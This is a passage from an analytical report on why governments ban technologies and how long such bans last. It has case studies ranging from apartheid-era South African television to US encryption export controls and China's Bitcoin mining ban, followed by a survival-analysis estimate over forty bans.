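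Reassuring evidence can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence on modified crops was also mostly reassuring and Europe's halt on approvals went on anyway. The difference was who had to be convinced. After 1975 a few hundred scientists and officials could agree to change a containment level, whereas European approval of a crop depended on governments whose voters disliked the product. Meanwhile, European patients with diabetes, who could see what the technology did for them, were injecting human insulin made by engineered bacteria, with little protest.

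Having one main funder helped a pause work but did not determine how it ended. Both American pauses on virus research took effect immediately because researchers depended on federal money. That dependence also let the government lift the first pause in 2017 and impose a broader one in 2025.

Scientists who met in Washington in 2015 said inherited gene editing should not proceed until researchers resolve the safety problems and society broadly agrees that a use is appropriate. Researchers are making progress on safety. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (June 2026) reported that researchers had used a newer method, often better than earlier ones, that may make it possible to engineer embryos. Nobody has said how to measure broad agreement, so the ban could continue even after the safety problems are resolved.

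## Have governments banned technologies to keep power or independence?

The pause on gene splicing ended because experiments showed that the danger was small. Experiments would not have ended it if the objection had been to the people who controlled the technology. Many bans rest on that kind of objection. Their motive is sovereignty, which can mean control at home, independence from foreigners or a lead over rivals.

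### South Africa without television

South Africa, the most industrialized country in Africa, had no television service until 5 January 1976. More than 130 countries already had one, according to Nixon's *The Devil in the Black Box*. Television is probably too limited in its uses to be a general purpose technology, but few governments have kept out a mass medium for so long.

No law banned television outright, but *Putting Up Screens* (Bevan, 2008) explains that only the state broadcaster could start a service, and it needed the government's approval to do so. The National Party, which came to power in 1948 and built the apartheid system of racial segregation, withheld approval for more than twenty years. Institutions could get permits for closed-circuit television.

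Ministers said that television cost too much, that the country was too mountainous and had too many languages, and that poor families would ruin themselves buying sets. The opposition pointed out that Southern Rhodesia, a poorer neighbor, had a profitable commercial service. The government produced more than 200 television films for foreign stations between 1958 and 1963, so it did not object to television abroad.

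Nixon thinks the main fear was cultural. Most programs would have come from the United States and Britain, and Afrikaner nationalists expected them to weaken the Afrikaans language and bring together groups that apartheid separated. Albert Hertzog, the minister responsible for broadcasting from 1958 to 1968, called television "spiritual dagga" (dagga is cannabis). Bevan objects that the censors who cut films could have cut television programs too. In her view, the party feared that voters would see other points of view and that advertisers would leave the Afrikaans newspapers that supported it. Hertzog was a director of one newspaper company, and Hendrik Verwoerd, prime minister from 1958 to 1966, had sat on the board of another. Bevan's account better explains why the party resisted even a censored state service for so long, since such a service would still have taken advertising from the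 newspapers.

The government had been refusing television since 1951, and Hertzog's successor was still refusing it in March 1969, a year after taking over. This is evidence against a popular story that Hertzog kept television out single-handedly and that it arrived because he lost his job. By March 1969 the party had split. Its new leader, John Vorster, had the support of Afrikaner businessmen who had grown rich in the 1960s and wanted closer ties with the rest of the world. That year the main Afrikaner business association joined its English-speaking counterpart in asking for television.

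In July 1969, hundreds of millions of people watched the moon landing live, while South Africans listened to it on the radio. Bevan (2008), in *Seeing Stars*, describes about twenty people who took a chartered plane to London to watch it in a hotel. Huge crowds went to see the film in Johannesburg a few days later. In December the government appointed a commission on television. The Conversation's *Propaganda machine to public good* (2026) attributes the change to the moon landing and not to any political shift, but the landing would probably have had little effect had Verwoerd and Hertzog still been in charge.

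Politicians also expected satellites to broadcast directly to homes soon, and cabinet ministers decided that a state service would be the best defense against these broadcasts. Nixon writes that from September 1969 any family with a television set and a rooftop dish costing 150 rand could receive foreign broadcasts. That date is almost certainly too early, because the satellites of the time sent signals so weak that only large ground stations could pick them up. The commission recommended television in 1971, although its chairman, Piet Meyer, had been one of television's main opponents.

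The service began with one channel, in Afrikaans and English, and channels for black viewers followed only in 1982. According to New Frame, television became the apartheid government's most powerful propaganda weapon. The end of the ban fits the legitimacy model of Coşgel and colleagues, because the government gave in once the Afrikaners who felt threatened by television lost influence in the party.

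### Romania's typewriters

A decree that took effect in communist Romania on 28 April 1983 required people to register their typewriters with the police, because anyone with a typewriter and carbon paper could publish without permission. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* reported that the decree's stated purpose was to stop people from typing anti-communist leaflets. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) noted that the new restrictions also covered copying machines.

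Pavel Câmpeanu, a sociologist who had once shared a prison cell with the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, described life under such rules in an essay he smuggled out of the country. The New York Review of Books published it anonymously in 1986, and RRCHNM, a history center at an American university, identifies him as the writer. According to a passage reproduced in Far Outliers (2022), owners had to take their typewriters to the police station every year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys. Each machine's type has its own small flaws, so the police could compare a leaflet with their samples and find the owner.

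This was a licensing rule, and it may not have been new. The CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950* (1950) describes a Romanian decree that required owners to register typewriters and duplicating machines, so that the authorities could confiscate them from people they did not trust. The CIA had not checked the information. If it is correct, officials must have let the first rule lapse or failed to enforce it, since they needed a second one 33 years later.

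Dissidents in Romania circulated fewer homemade publications than those in Poland, Hungary or Czechoslovakia. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* (2016) attributes this to the country's political police, the most repressive in the Soviet bloc. The typewriter registration rule was only one of the police's tools, so nobody can say how much it achieved alone. It also didn't stop texts from coming in from abroad. Ernő Borbély, a Hungarian-speaking philosophy teacher, got banned writings from Hungary, Austria and France, and hoped to have his group's work read on Western radio stations that Romanians could hear. The rule lasted less than seven years, until the revolution of December 1989.

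### China adopts the internet and filters it

China's government wanted the internet but did not want its people to use it freely. At first, the obstacle to connecting came from the United States. CNNIC's *The Internet Timeline of China 1986~2003*, an official history, records that in June 1992 a manager at the US National Science Foundation told a Chinese researcher that there was a political barrier, because many American government bodies were online. China got a full connection in 1994.

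Feir (1997), in *Regulations Restricting Internet Access*, calls the Chinese government's position a paradox, because it needed computer networks to modernize the country but feared an uncontrolled exchange of information. The State Council responded with rules that it issued in February 1996 and amended the next year. Under these rules, which appear in English in DigiChina's *Provisional Computer Information Network International Interconnection Management Regulations* (1997), all international traffic had to pass through channels that the posts ministry provided, and nobody could set up a separate connection.

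Filtering is possible because foreign traffic enters through a small number of gateways. Equipment there can check each request against lists of forbidden addresses and words, then give the user's computer a false address or break off the connection. Domestic websites and internet companies have to censor themselves or risk losing their licenses.

Many experts expected China's internet filter to fail. In 1997, Kozik compared it to the Great Wall, which had not kept out the Mongols. China had 620,000 internet users that October and now has more than 1.1 billion, and the filter is still in place. Many people get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a computer abroad.

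The filter doesn't need to stop everyone, because most users have little reason to get past it. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at Beijing universities free tools for doing so. Nearly half never used them, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites until the researchers encouraged them to. Chinese companies also offer their own search engines, video sites and messaging apps, so the average user loses much less than they would without the internet. This use ban has lasted thirty years, and the internet is certainly a general purpose technology. China's government never had to give up the internet's economic benefits, whereas South Africa's had to choose between having television and not having it, at least until it was confident that it could control television.

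### The railway that China bought and tore up

In the 1870s, China's Qing dynasty cared more about who owned a railway than about how passengers might use it. Foreign merchants in Shanghai, led by the British firm Jardine, Matheson & Co., bought a strip of land, saying it was for a road, and built a narrow-gauge railway on it. The line ran about nine miles from the city to the port of Woosung. The merchants began running trains in 1876 without the government's permission, and a train killed a man that August.

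After talks with British diplomats, Qing officials agreed to buy the line in installments for 285,000 taels of silver. The company ran it until the final payment in October 1877. The governor-general, Shen Baozhen, then had workers take up the track and ship the materials to Taiwan, where another official hoped to use them.

Conservatives at court said that railways would help invaders, damage fields and disturb *feng shui*, the harmony between buildings and the landscape. Shen is a poor example of this attitude, because he had run a navy yard that built steamships. The government also paid for the railway and tried to reuse it, which suggests that it objected mainly to foreigners having built it by deception on Chinese soil, rather than to the machines themselves. In Russia, by contrast, some of Nicholas I's ministers worried about what railways would do to his own subjects.

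China did not ban railways after 1877. A Chinese mining company opened a short coal line near Tangshan in 1881, and that one survived and grew. But officials at court argued over almost every proposal, and by the mid-1890s the country had only a few hundred miles of track.

After Japan defeated China in 1895, the court became much more willing to build railways. It put the industrialist Sheng Xuanhuai in charge of a national railway administration, and a new line from Shanghai to Woosung opened on 1 September 1898, along much the same route as the line Shen had torn up. The defeat had also left the government too weak to refuse foreigners, and within a few years Russia, Germany and France all obtained the right to build railways in China. The government borrowed abroad to build its own. By 1911 China had about 9,000 kilometers of track, and foreigners owned or had financed much of it. That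 year the government took over railway projects that Chinese investors had started and pledged them to foreign lenders. The protests that followed helped bring down the dynasty.

China's refusal to allow railways lasted about two decades and ended in more of the foreign control it was supposed to prevent. Allowing the nine-mile narrow-gauge railway in 1876 might not have avoided this, since the Ottoman Empire let foreigners build railways from the 1850s and also ended up in debt to foreign lenders. China's weakness was mainly military and financial, and such a short railway would not have changed that.

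### Huawei and 5G

Governments that exclude the Chinese company Huawei from their mobile networks still build 5G, the current generation of the technology, with equipment from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung. Australia was the first to exclude Huawei, in August 2018. Its officials feared that a Chinese company might have to obey orders from Beijing to spy on a network or switch it off.

Britain's ban on Huawei equipment shows how much the concern is about dependence. Since 2010, Huawei had paid for a center near Oxford where staff under British government oversight examined its equipment. In 2019 the center's oversight board reported serious flaws in the company's software engineering, but did not attribute them to the Chinese state. In January 2020 the government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of the 5G network. Six months later it banned purchases of new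 Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

Nobody had found a hidden back door in those six months. Britain's ban followed from a change to American export rules in May 2020, which stopped Huawei from getting chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could not vouch for the replacements. American officials had also lobbied Britain hard for years.

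These exclusions have been slow and expensive, but none of the main ones has ended.

| Country | Decision | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Excluded Huawei from 5G in August 2018 | In force |
| United States | Barred federal subsidies for its equipment in 2019–2020, and new approvals in 2022 | In force; Congress has provided about $5 billion to replace it in small networks |
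| Britain | Banned purchases and ordered removal in July 2020 | Operators have until the end of 2027 |
| Germany | Agreed removal with operators in July 2024 | Deadline for the network core is the end of this month; for management software in the rest, the end of 2029 |

Germany took longest because its operators had bought the most from Huawei. The European Commission had been asking EU countries to restrict risky suppliers since 2020, but many did little, and in January 2026 it proposed making such restrictions binding. As with nuclear power, bans were easiest for countries with the least to give up. Australia acted before its operators had built 5G networks, so it had no 5G equipment to remove.

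### India and TikTok

On 15 June 2020, 20 Indian soldiers died in a fight with Chinese soldiers on the two countries' disputed border in the Himalayas. Two weeks later India blocked 59 Chinese apps, including the video app TikTok, which had about 200 million Indian users. The government used a law that lets it block online material to protect India's sovereignty and security, and it made the block permanent in January 2021.

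Indian officials said TikTok and the other apps were sending Indians' data abroad without permission, a concern also cited later in bans on DeepSeek. That may have been true, but officials had known about it for years and acted two weeks after the border battle with China. Unlike the Italian regulator with ChatGPT, they also didn't list changes that would end the ban. The border conflict explains the ban better than the apps' data practices do.

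India's TikTok ban was effective because Indians lost little by it. Instagram launched its own short-video service in India within days, and YouTube followed in September. Indian start-ups also tried to replace TikTok, but most of the audience went to the American companies, so India stopped depending on a Chinese platform and came to depend more on American ones. Determined users can still reach TikTok with a VPN, but few people make TikTok videos for Indians because most Indians can't watch them.

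Relations between the two countries have since improved, but India's ban on TikTok still appears to be in force after more than six years. In August 2025 some Indians could open TikTok's website, and newspapers reported its return, but the government denied lifting the ban. In the United States, Congress passed a law in 2024 that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner gave up control of the American business. A new company with mostly American and other non-Chinese investors took over that business in January 2026.

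### Britain tries to keep its machines at home

British governments in the eighteenth century wanted to stop other countries from getting machines that British manufacturers already used. Parliament first tried to control skilled workers, with an act of 1719 that punished anyone who recruited them to work abroad in trades such as wool, iron and clockmaking. A worker already abroad who ignored an official order to return within six months lost the right to inherit property in Britain. In 1750 Parliament raised the penalties and covered more textile trades.

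A second group of laws restricted the export of machines. An act of 1774 prohibited the export of tools for making cotton and linen cloth. Parliament added drawings and models in 1781, and tools for the iron and steel industries in 1785. The iron and steel ban was temporary at first and became permanent in 1795.

Customs officers caught some of the smuggling. In 1787, Tench Coxe, a Philadelphia merchant who wanted to start an American cotton industry, paid an agent to obtain models of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines, but British officials seized the trunk that held them.

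Two years later Samuel Slater left for New York. He had spent more than six years as an apprentice at a cotton mill in Derbyshire that belonged to one of Arkwright's partners, and knew how to run it. He told nobody his plans, is said to have dressed as a farm laborer, and took no drawings. In Rhode Island a merchant named Moses Brown had already bought spinning machines that local mechanics had copied, but could not get them to work. Slater rebuilt them with the mechanics' help, and the mill began spinning by water power in December 1790.

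Brown's useless machines show why the law against emigration mattered more than the law against exports. A copy of a machine was not enough without somebody who knew how to set it up, how fast to run it and what to do when the thread broke. That person could cross the Atlantic carrying nothing that would alert an officer. Visitors could also take knowledge out of Britain. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills from 1810 to 1812 and studied their power looms. Within a few years, his company was weaving cloth near Boston on its own version.

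Other Europeans had also acquired British textile technology. A German merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, opened a mill using Arkwright's methods near Düsseldorf in the 1780s and named it Cromford, after Arkwright's village. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, began building textile machines in what is now Belgium around 1799. By one estimate, about 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent in the mid-1820s.

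It is hard to tell how much the laws slowed this down. The United States got a working Arkwright mill about twenty years after he patented his machine, but American farms competed for workers and the country had little capital, so mills might have come late even without the British laws. The laws probably had more effect on heavy and precise machinery, which was hard to hide and hard to copy, than on designs that someone could remember.

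Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824, after 105 years. A committee under the radical politician Joseph Hume had heard that skilled workers went abroad anyway, and that those who did were afraid to come home. The ban on exporting machines lasted longer because manufacturers disagreed about it. Cotton spinners wanted to keep the best machines from their foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted to sell them abroad. From 1825 the government licensed some exports case by case. By the early 1840s workshops in Belgium, France and the United States were selling good machines, so the ban mostly sent customers to them. Parliament ended it in 1843.

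### Encryption as a munition

The United States had a very similar policy for encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. American spy agencies had gained a great deal from reading other countries' messages and did not want to help those countries hide them. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 let the president list military goods that nobody could export without a license from the State Department. This Munitions List included encryption software, alongside tanks and missiles. The State Department consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, before deciding on a license.

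Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, so the export controls denied access to foreigners. In practice the NSA allowed exports only if the encryption was weak enough to break. Encryption strength depends mostly on key length, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. From 1992 companies could easily get approval to export programs with 40-bit keys. The table assumes an eavesdropper whose computers test a billion keys a second.

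| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | about 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore produced a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days with his institute's idle computers. This showed foreign customers that the 40-bit version might not protect their credit card numbers.

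Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a license before putting it online, because foreigners could then download it. He sued in 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, arguing that the rule violated his freedom of speech.

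His argument depended on whether computer code counts as speech. The government argued that code is a device because it makes a machine do something. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is a language and therefore speech. She later struck down the licensing rules as censorship before publication. A federal appeals panel agreed with her in May 1999 by two votes to one. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the case never produced a final judgment on the controls.

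The government had been retreating the whole time.

- In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys.
- In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products, and allowed stronger ones for banks and some other industries.
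- In January 2000 it let companies export most retail products of any strength after a single review, and let people publish source code online if they told the government where it was.

Bernstein's case probably sped this up, since officials risked losing in a higher court, but it can't be the only reason, because the government took the first step while it was still fighting him. Software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors who sold strong encryption without restriction, and a majority of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill that would have ended most of the controls. Evidence about key length also mattered. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000, so the strength the government was offering exporters was no longer secure.

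The controls had also stopped working. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies spread abroad almost immediately. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and gave up without charging him. The rules did not cover printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and produced a legal copy. PGP was much easier to take abroad than the mill methods Slater had spent years learning.

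France restricted encryption inside its own borders. The government had long treated encryption as a weapon of war, and a 1990 law still required people to get authorization before they encrypted messages to keep them secret. The law was meant to let the police and intelligence services read what people in France wrote, so it was closer to Romania's typewriter decree than to the American controls. It also made French companies easier to spy on. In January 1999 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that the government would let people use encryption freely, and in March it allowed keys of up to 128 bits without authorization. Parliament removed the remaining limits on use in 2004.

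### Bitcoin mining in China

This report includes China's ban on cryptocurrency mining because researchers have measured how far people evaded it. Nobody counted how many spinning machines smugglers shipped out of Britain or how many foreigners used PGP. Cryptocurrency is not clearly a general purpose technology, since people use it mostly to speculate and to move money, and few other industries have built on it.

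Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, has no central bank. Miners around the world run computers that compete to solve a guessing puzzle, and the winner adds the latest payments to the shared record and receives new coins. Miners are likely to earn more if their computers make more guesses per second, but guessing uses electricity, so they look for places where it is cheap. Many found it in the coal regions of Xinjiang and the hydropower regions of Sichuan.

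In May 2021 China's State Council called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, and in September the authorities declared all cryptocurrency business illegal. They cited financial risk and wasted energy. They also had an interest in controlling how money leaves the country, which cryptocurrency makes harder. Provinces shut down mines within weeks, and some owners shipped their machines to Kazakhstan and Texas.

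| Date | China's estimated share of world Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |
| October 2025 | 14% |

The figures up to 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. It asked mining pools, which combine many miners' computers and share the earnings, where their members' internet addresses were located. The last figure comes from Hashrate Index, a company that tracks the industry using a different method, so the fall from 21% to 14% may not be real.

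The 0% is certainly wrong, because a fifth of the world's mining can't have left China in June and returned in September. The Cambridge researchers think that many miners kept working through the summer behind foreign internet addresses, then stopped hiding once the crackdown seemed to ease. The July and August figures alone would have made the ban look completely effective.

Even the 14% share understates how much mining came back, because the computing power of the whole Bitcoin network grew about sixfold between May 2021 and October 2025. That makes 14% of the later total roughly twice as much as 44% of the earlier one. The ban drove the largest operations abroad, and the United States became the leading country for mining. But local governments with surplus electricity or half-empty data centers had little reason to look closely at paying tenants.

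## How long do bans last, and what ends them?

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is more than five years old and still in force, so nobody knows yet how long it will last. Many other bans are also still in force, and Kevin Kelly left them all out of his chart. They can be included by using survival analysis, the method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

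### Forty bans

The table covers forty restrictions that a public authority imposed and that have a known starting date. When several governments shut out the same supplier or crop, the table counts their bans as one, starting from the earliest. It leaves out voluntary pauses, such as the 1974 pause on gene splicing, and rules with no clear start, such as France's limits on encryption. Lengths are rounded to the nearest year, as of December 2026.

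| Ban | Motive | Start | End | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England: gig mills | Jobs | 1552 | 1809 | 257 | Evasion; no harm to cloth |
| German empire: ribbon looms | Jobs | 1685 | 1765 (Saxony) | 80 | Evasion; rival towns |
| Germany: cigar machines | Jobs | 1933 | 1950s | About 20 | Foreign rivals |
| Sweden: computer files without a permit | Privacy | 1973 | 1998 | 25 | Too many files to check |
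| San Francisco: facial recognition by the city | Privacy | 2019 | In force | 8 | |
| New Orleans: police facial recognition | Privacy | 2020 | 2022 | 2 | Rising crime |
| Virginia: police facial recognition | Privacy | 2021 | 2022 | 1 | Rising crime; lobbying |
| Italy: ChatGPT | Privacy | 2023 | 2023 | 29 days | Supplier's changes |
| Italy: DeepSeek's chatbot | Privacy | 2025 | In force | 2 | |
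| EU: prohibited AI practices | Privacy | 2025 | In force | 2 | |
| Britain: horseless vehicles without a crew | Safety | 1865 | 1896 | 31 | Foreign lead in cars |
| Graubünden: cars | Safety | 1900 | 1925 | 25 | Rival resorts |
| Prince Edward Island: cars | Safety | 1908 | 1919 | 11 | Islanders bought cars |
| Bermuda: cars | Safety | 1908 | 1946 | 38 | Failure of the substitute railway |
| United States: supersonic flight over land | Safety | 1973 | Repeal ordered 2025 | 52 | Quieter aircraft |
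| Cambridge, Massachusetts: riskier gene splicing | Safety | 1976 | 1977 | 7 months | Agreed safeguards |
| Austria: nuclear power | Safety | 1978 | In force | 48 | |
| Denmark: nuclear power | Safety | 1985 | In force | 42 | |
| Italy: nuclear power | Safety | 1987 | In force | 39 | |
| EU: new modified crops | Safety | 1998 | 2004 | 6 | New labeling rules |
| Belgium: nuclear power | Safety | 2003 | 2025 | 22 | Energy crisis |
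| Germany: nuclear power | Safety | 2011 | In force | 15 | |
| United States: funds for riskier virus research | Safety | 2014 | 2017 | 3 | End of the official review |
| EU countries: planting modified crops | Safety | 2015 | In force | 11 | |
| Taiwan: nuclear power after 2025 | Safety | 2017 | 2018 | 2 | Referendum |
| Switzerland: new reactors | Safety | 2017 | In force | 9 | |
| United States: funds for dangerous pathogen research | Safety | 2025 | In force | 2 | |
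| Illinois: AI as therapist or college teacher | Safety | 2025 | In force | 1 | |
| Japan: implanting edited embryos | Safety | 2026 | In force | 5 months | |
| Britain: emigration of skilled workers | Sovereignty | 1719 | 1824 | 105 | Evasion |
| Britain: export of textile machines | Sovereignty | 1774 | 1843 | 69 | Foreign workshops caught up |
| South Africa: television | Sovereignty | 1951 | 1976 | 25 | Opponents lost influence |
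| United States: export of strong encryption | Sovereignty | 1976 | 2000 | 24 | Evasion; foreign rivals |
| Romania: unregistered typewriters | Sovereignty | 1983 | 1989 | 7 | Revolution |
| China: unfiltered internet | Sovereignty | 1996 | In force | 31 | |
| Several governments: Huawei in mobile networks | Sovereignty | 2018 | In force | 8 | |
| India: TikTok | Sovereignty | 2020 | In force | 6 | |
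| China: cryptocurrency mining | Sovereignty | 2021 | In force | 6 | |
| Several governments: DeepSeek on official devices | Sovereignty | 2025 | In force | 2 | |
| Ottoman Empire: printing religious books | Religion | 1727 | 1874 | 147 | Objection faded |

Several entries are judgment calls. The table lists England's gig mill act under jobs because the shearmen defended it to protect their jobs, although its preamble cited the quality of cloth. It lists Bermuda's car ban under safety, though the wish to please tourists explains the ban better. Like AI Impacts, it treats Italy's refusal of nuclear power as unbroken since 1987, although Berlusconi's 2009 law would have ended the refusal if voters had not rejected the law. It treats Taiwan's nuclear phase-out law as ending in 2018, when voters repealed it, but the reactors still closed on schedule.

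### The estimate

The product-limit formula gives the chance that a ban lasts longer than t years:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n)

The product runs over every age up to t at which a ban ended. At each of those ages, d is the number of bans that ended and n is the number still in force just before that age. A ban still in force today counts in n up to its present age, but never in d.

For the first year, the calculation has three steps. Italy's order against ChatGPT ended after 29 days, when all forty bans were in force, which gives 1 − 1/40. The Cambridge moratorium ended after seven months. By that age n is 38, because the ChatGPT order is gone and Japan's law is only five months old. Virginia's ban ended after a year, when n is 37. So

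S(1) = 39/40 × 37/38 × 36/37 = 0.924.

The same steps continue to thirty years.

| Age in years | Bans ending (d) | Still in force just before (n) | 1 − d/n | S so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 36/37 | 92.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 35 | 33/35 | 87.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 29 | 28/29 | 84.1% |
| 6 | 1 | 28 | 27/28 | 81.1% |
| 7 | 1 | 25 | 24/25 | 77.8% |
| 11 | 1 | 21 | 20/21 | 74.1% |
| 20 | 1 | 18 | 17/18 | 70.0% |
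| 22 | 1 | 17 | 16/17 | 65.9% |
| 24 | 1 | 16 | 15/16 | 61.8% |
| 25 | 3 | 15 | 12/15 | 49.4% |

The estimated share of bans still in force is 78% after ten years, unchanged since the seventh because no ban ended in between. It is 49% after thirty years, unchanged since the twenty-fifth for the same reason. Counting only the 23 finished bans, as Kelly's chart does, gives lower shares of 87% after one year, 65% after ten and 35% after thirty.

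The figures are rough. If Prince Edward Island's ban ended in 1917, when the legislature voted to lift it, instead of 1919, when it no longer applied anywhere in the province, the ten-year figure drops to 74%. Even if the forty bans were a random sample, the thirty-year figure would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way.

### Does the motive matter?

Here is the same calculation for each motive separately.

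| Motive | Bans | Still in force | Last more than 10 years | Last more than 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 3 | 0 | 100% | 67% |
| Privacy | 7 | 3 | 57% | 0% |
| Safety | 19 | 9 | 76% | 52% |
| Sovereignty | 10 | 5 | 86% | 51% |

Three job-protection bans are too few to show that job protection produces the most durable bans, and people ignored two of the three for long stretches. The zero for privacy rests on a single case, since Sweden's permit system is the only privacy rule here that has had time to reach ten years. The results for safety and sovereignty bans are too close to rank.

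How long a ban lasts seems to depend more on whether it has a condition for ending than on why it was imposed. Three of the safety bans had such a condition from the start or gained one early: the Cambridge moratorium, the first American pause on virus research and Europe's halt on new crops. All three ended within six years. Of the other safety bans, only Taiwan's ended within ten years.

### Why these are not true rates

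Ten of the forty bans began before 1950, and all ten lasted at least eleven years. Governments before 1950 surely adopted some bans that collapsed within months, but historians have had little reason to write about them. Among the thirty bans that began after 1950, the estimated share still in force falls to 69% at ten years and 38% at thirty. This is consistent with Kelly's claim that bans are getting shorter, but the absence of short early bans from the record would produce the same pattern.

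The formula also assumes that today's unfinished bans will behave like the older ones. So the estimated chance that India's TikTok ban lasts thirty years depends largely on how long the bans on cars in the Alps and television in South Africa lasted. The bans also aren't independent, so the forty cases contain less information than forty independent ones would. Several countries turned against nuclear power after the same accidents, and one government's decision about a Chinese supplier often influenced the next government's.

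Larger collections don't solve the problem, because their compilers were looking for examples of restraint. Matthijs Maas has gathered many candidate cases and summarizes them in an essay for Verfassungsblog. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they started or considered. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. The United States gave up Project Westford, a plan to reflect radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit, and never built Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb. In most of these cases a government dropped its own project without forbidding anyone else to pursue it. The cases bear on how often states hold back, but they don't belong in a table of how long bans last.

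Critics reply that many of these projects died because they cost too much or did not work. Maas says, for example, that electric cars matched petrol cars in the American market in the 1900s, then lost ground because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. Weak batteries are a simpler explanation. The energy that a battery of a given size can hold rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020, and the batteries in early cars held far less than modern ones. Batteries might have improved sooner if more people had wanted the cars, but that is hard to test. Maas accepts that cost or redundancy explains some of the cases, and he lists cost among the reasons for abandoning nuclear-powered aircraft. Keeping those cases in the list exaggerates how often governments have given up technologies they had good reason to pursue.

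The Resisted Technological Temptations Project at AI Impacts is stricter, because it includes only technologies that people had a large incentive to pursue. It has investigated three cases in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet by geoengineering would bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. All three cases of restraint continue today, but that is no evidence that restraint lasts, because the project selects technologies that people did not pursue.

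It is also unclear whether the people who held back a technology would have gained from it themselves, which AI Impacts names as its biggest doubt about the cases. Earlier covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from them. This matters because it is much easier to give up a gain that would have gone to other people than to give up one's own.

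Two of the three cases don't involve a ban in the usual sense. The main obstacle to geoengineering was disapproval from climate scientists and activists. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold, but campaigners still stopped experiments. Challenge trials need approval from ethics boards, and researchers ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018. An informal norm can evidently last for decades, and a parliament can't end it by repealing a law.

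### What ended the bans

Ten of the nineteen safety bans have ended, and at most two of them, the Cambridge moratorium and the American rule on supersonic flight, ended mainly because the danger had shrunk or people understood it better. AI Impacts suggests this is because regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but they get little credit if it goes well, and nobody holds them to account for refusing something good. They therefore have little reason to lift a ban, even when evidence of safety would allow them to.

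Governments usually ended bans because of their economic cost, especially when others were profiting from the banned technology. Graubünden's resorts, Germany's cigar makers and Britain's would-be car makers all had competitors who could use what they could not. That pressure takes time to build, and these bans lasted between about 20 and 31 years. It also requires a market that crosses the border. Businesses in Vienna, for example, don't lose customers because a Czech power station runs on uranium.

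A crisis can make a ban's drawbacks grow much faster, as crime did in Virginia and New Orleans and the war in Ukraine did in Belgium. However, a crisis can end a ban only if the technology can still be brought back. A ban that has been in force long enough can continue after support for it fades, as Germany's nuclear ban did, because by then the fuel and the trained staff are gone.

The ban in Italy ended soonest, and it was suppliers who ended it, but suppliers can end a ban only when they can change what the regulator objects to. Sometimes they can change even foreign ownership. TikTok's owner escaped an American ban by giving up control of its business there.

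Some bans ended because their supporters became fewer or weaker. Farmers on Prince Edward Island began buying cars, and the Afrikaners who feared television in South Africa lost control of their party. A good substitute can make a ban last longer, as YouTube and Instagram have done for India's ban on TikTok. Bermuda's railway was too poor a substitute for cars to keep the ban on them in place.

Evasion ends a ban slowly, because a law that people can easily evade bothers nobody enough to repeal it. Samuel Slater took his knowledge of cotton mills to New York in the seventieth year of Britain's ban on the emigration of skilled workers, and Parliament repealed the ban 35 years later. For bans like this one, the length in the table is a poor guide to how long people obeyed.

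Only Romania's typewriter rule ended because a regime fell. Germany's cigar law outlived the Nazi government by several years. This is mild evidence against expecting a change of rulers to end a ban, at least when the ban protects a business that survives the change.

### How much do threatened industries slow a technology?

Forty hand-picked cases can't show how common any of these causes is. There are better data on one of them, resistance from people who profit from the older technology. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) tracks the spread of twenty technologies through 23 rich countries over two centuries.

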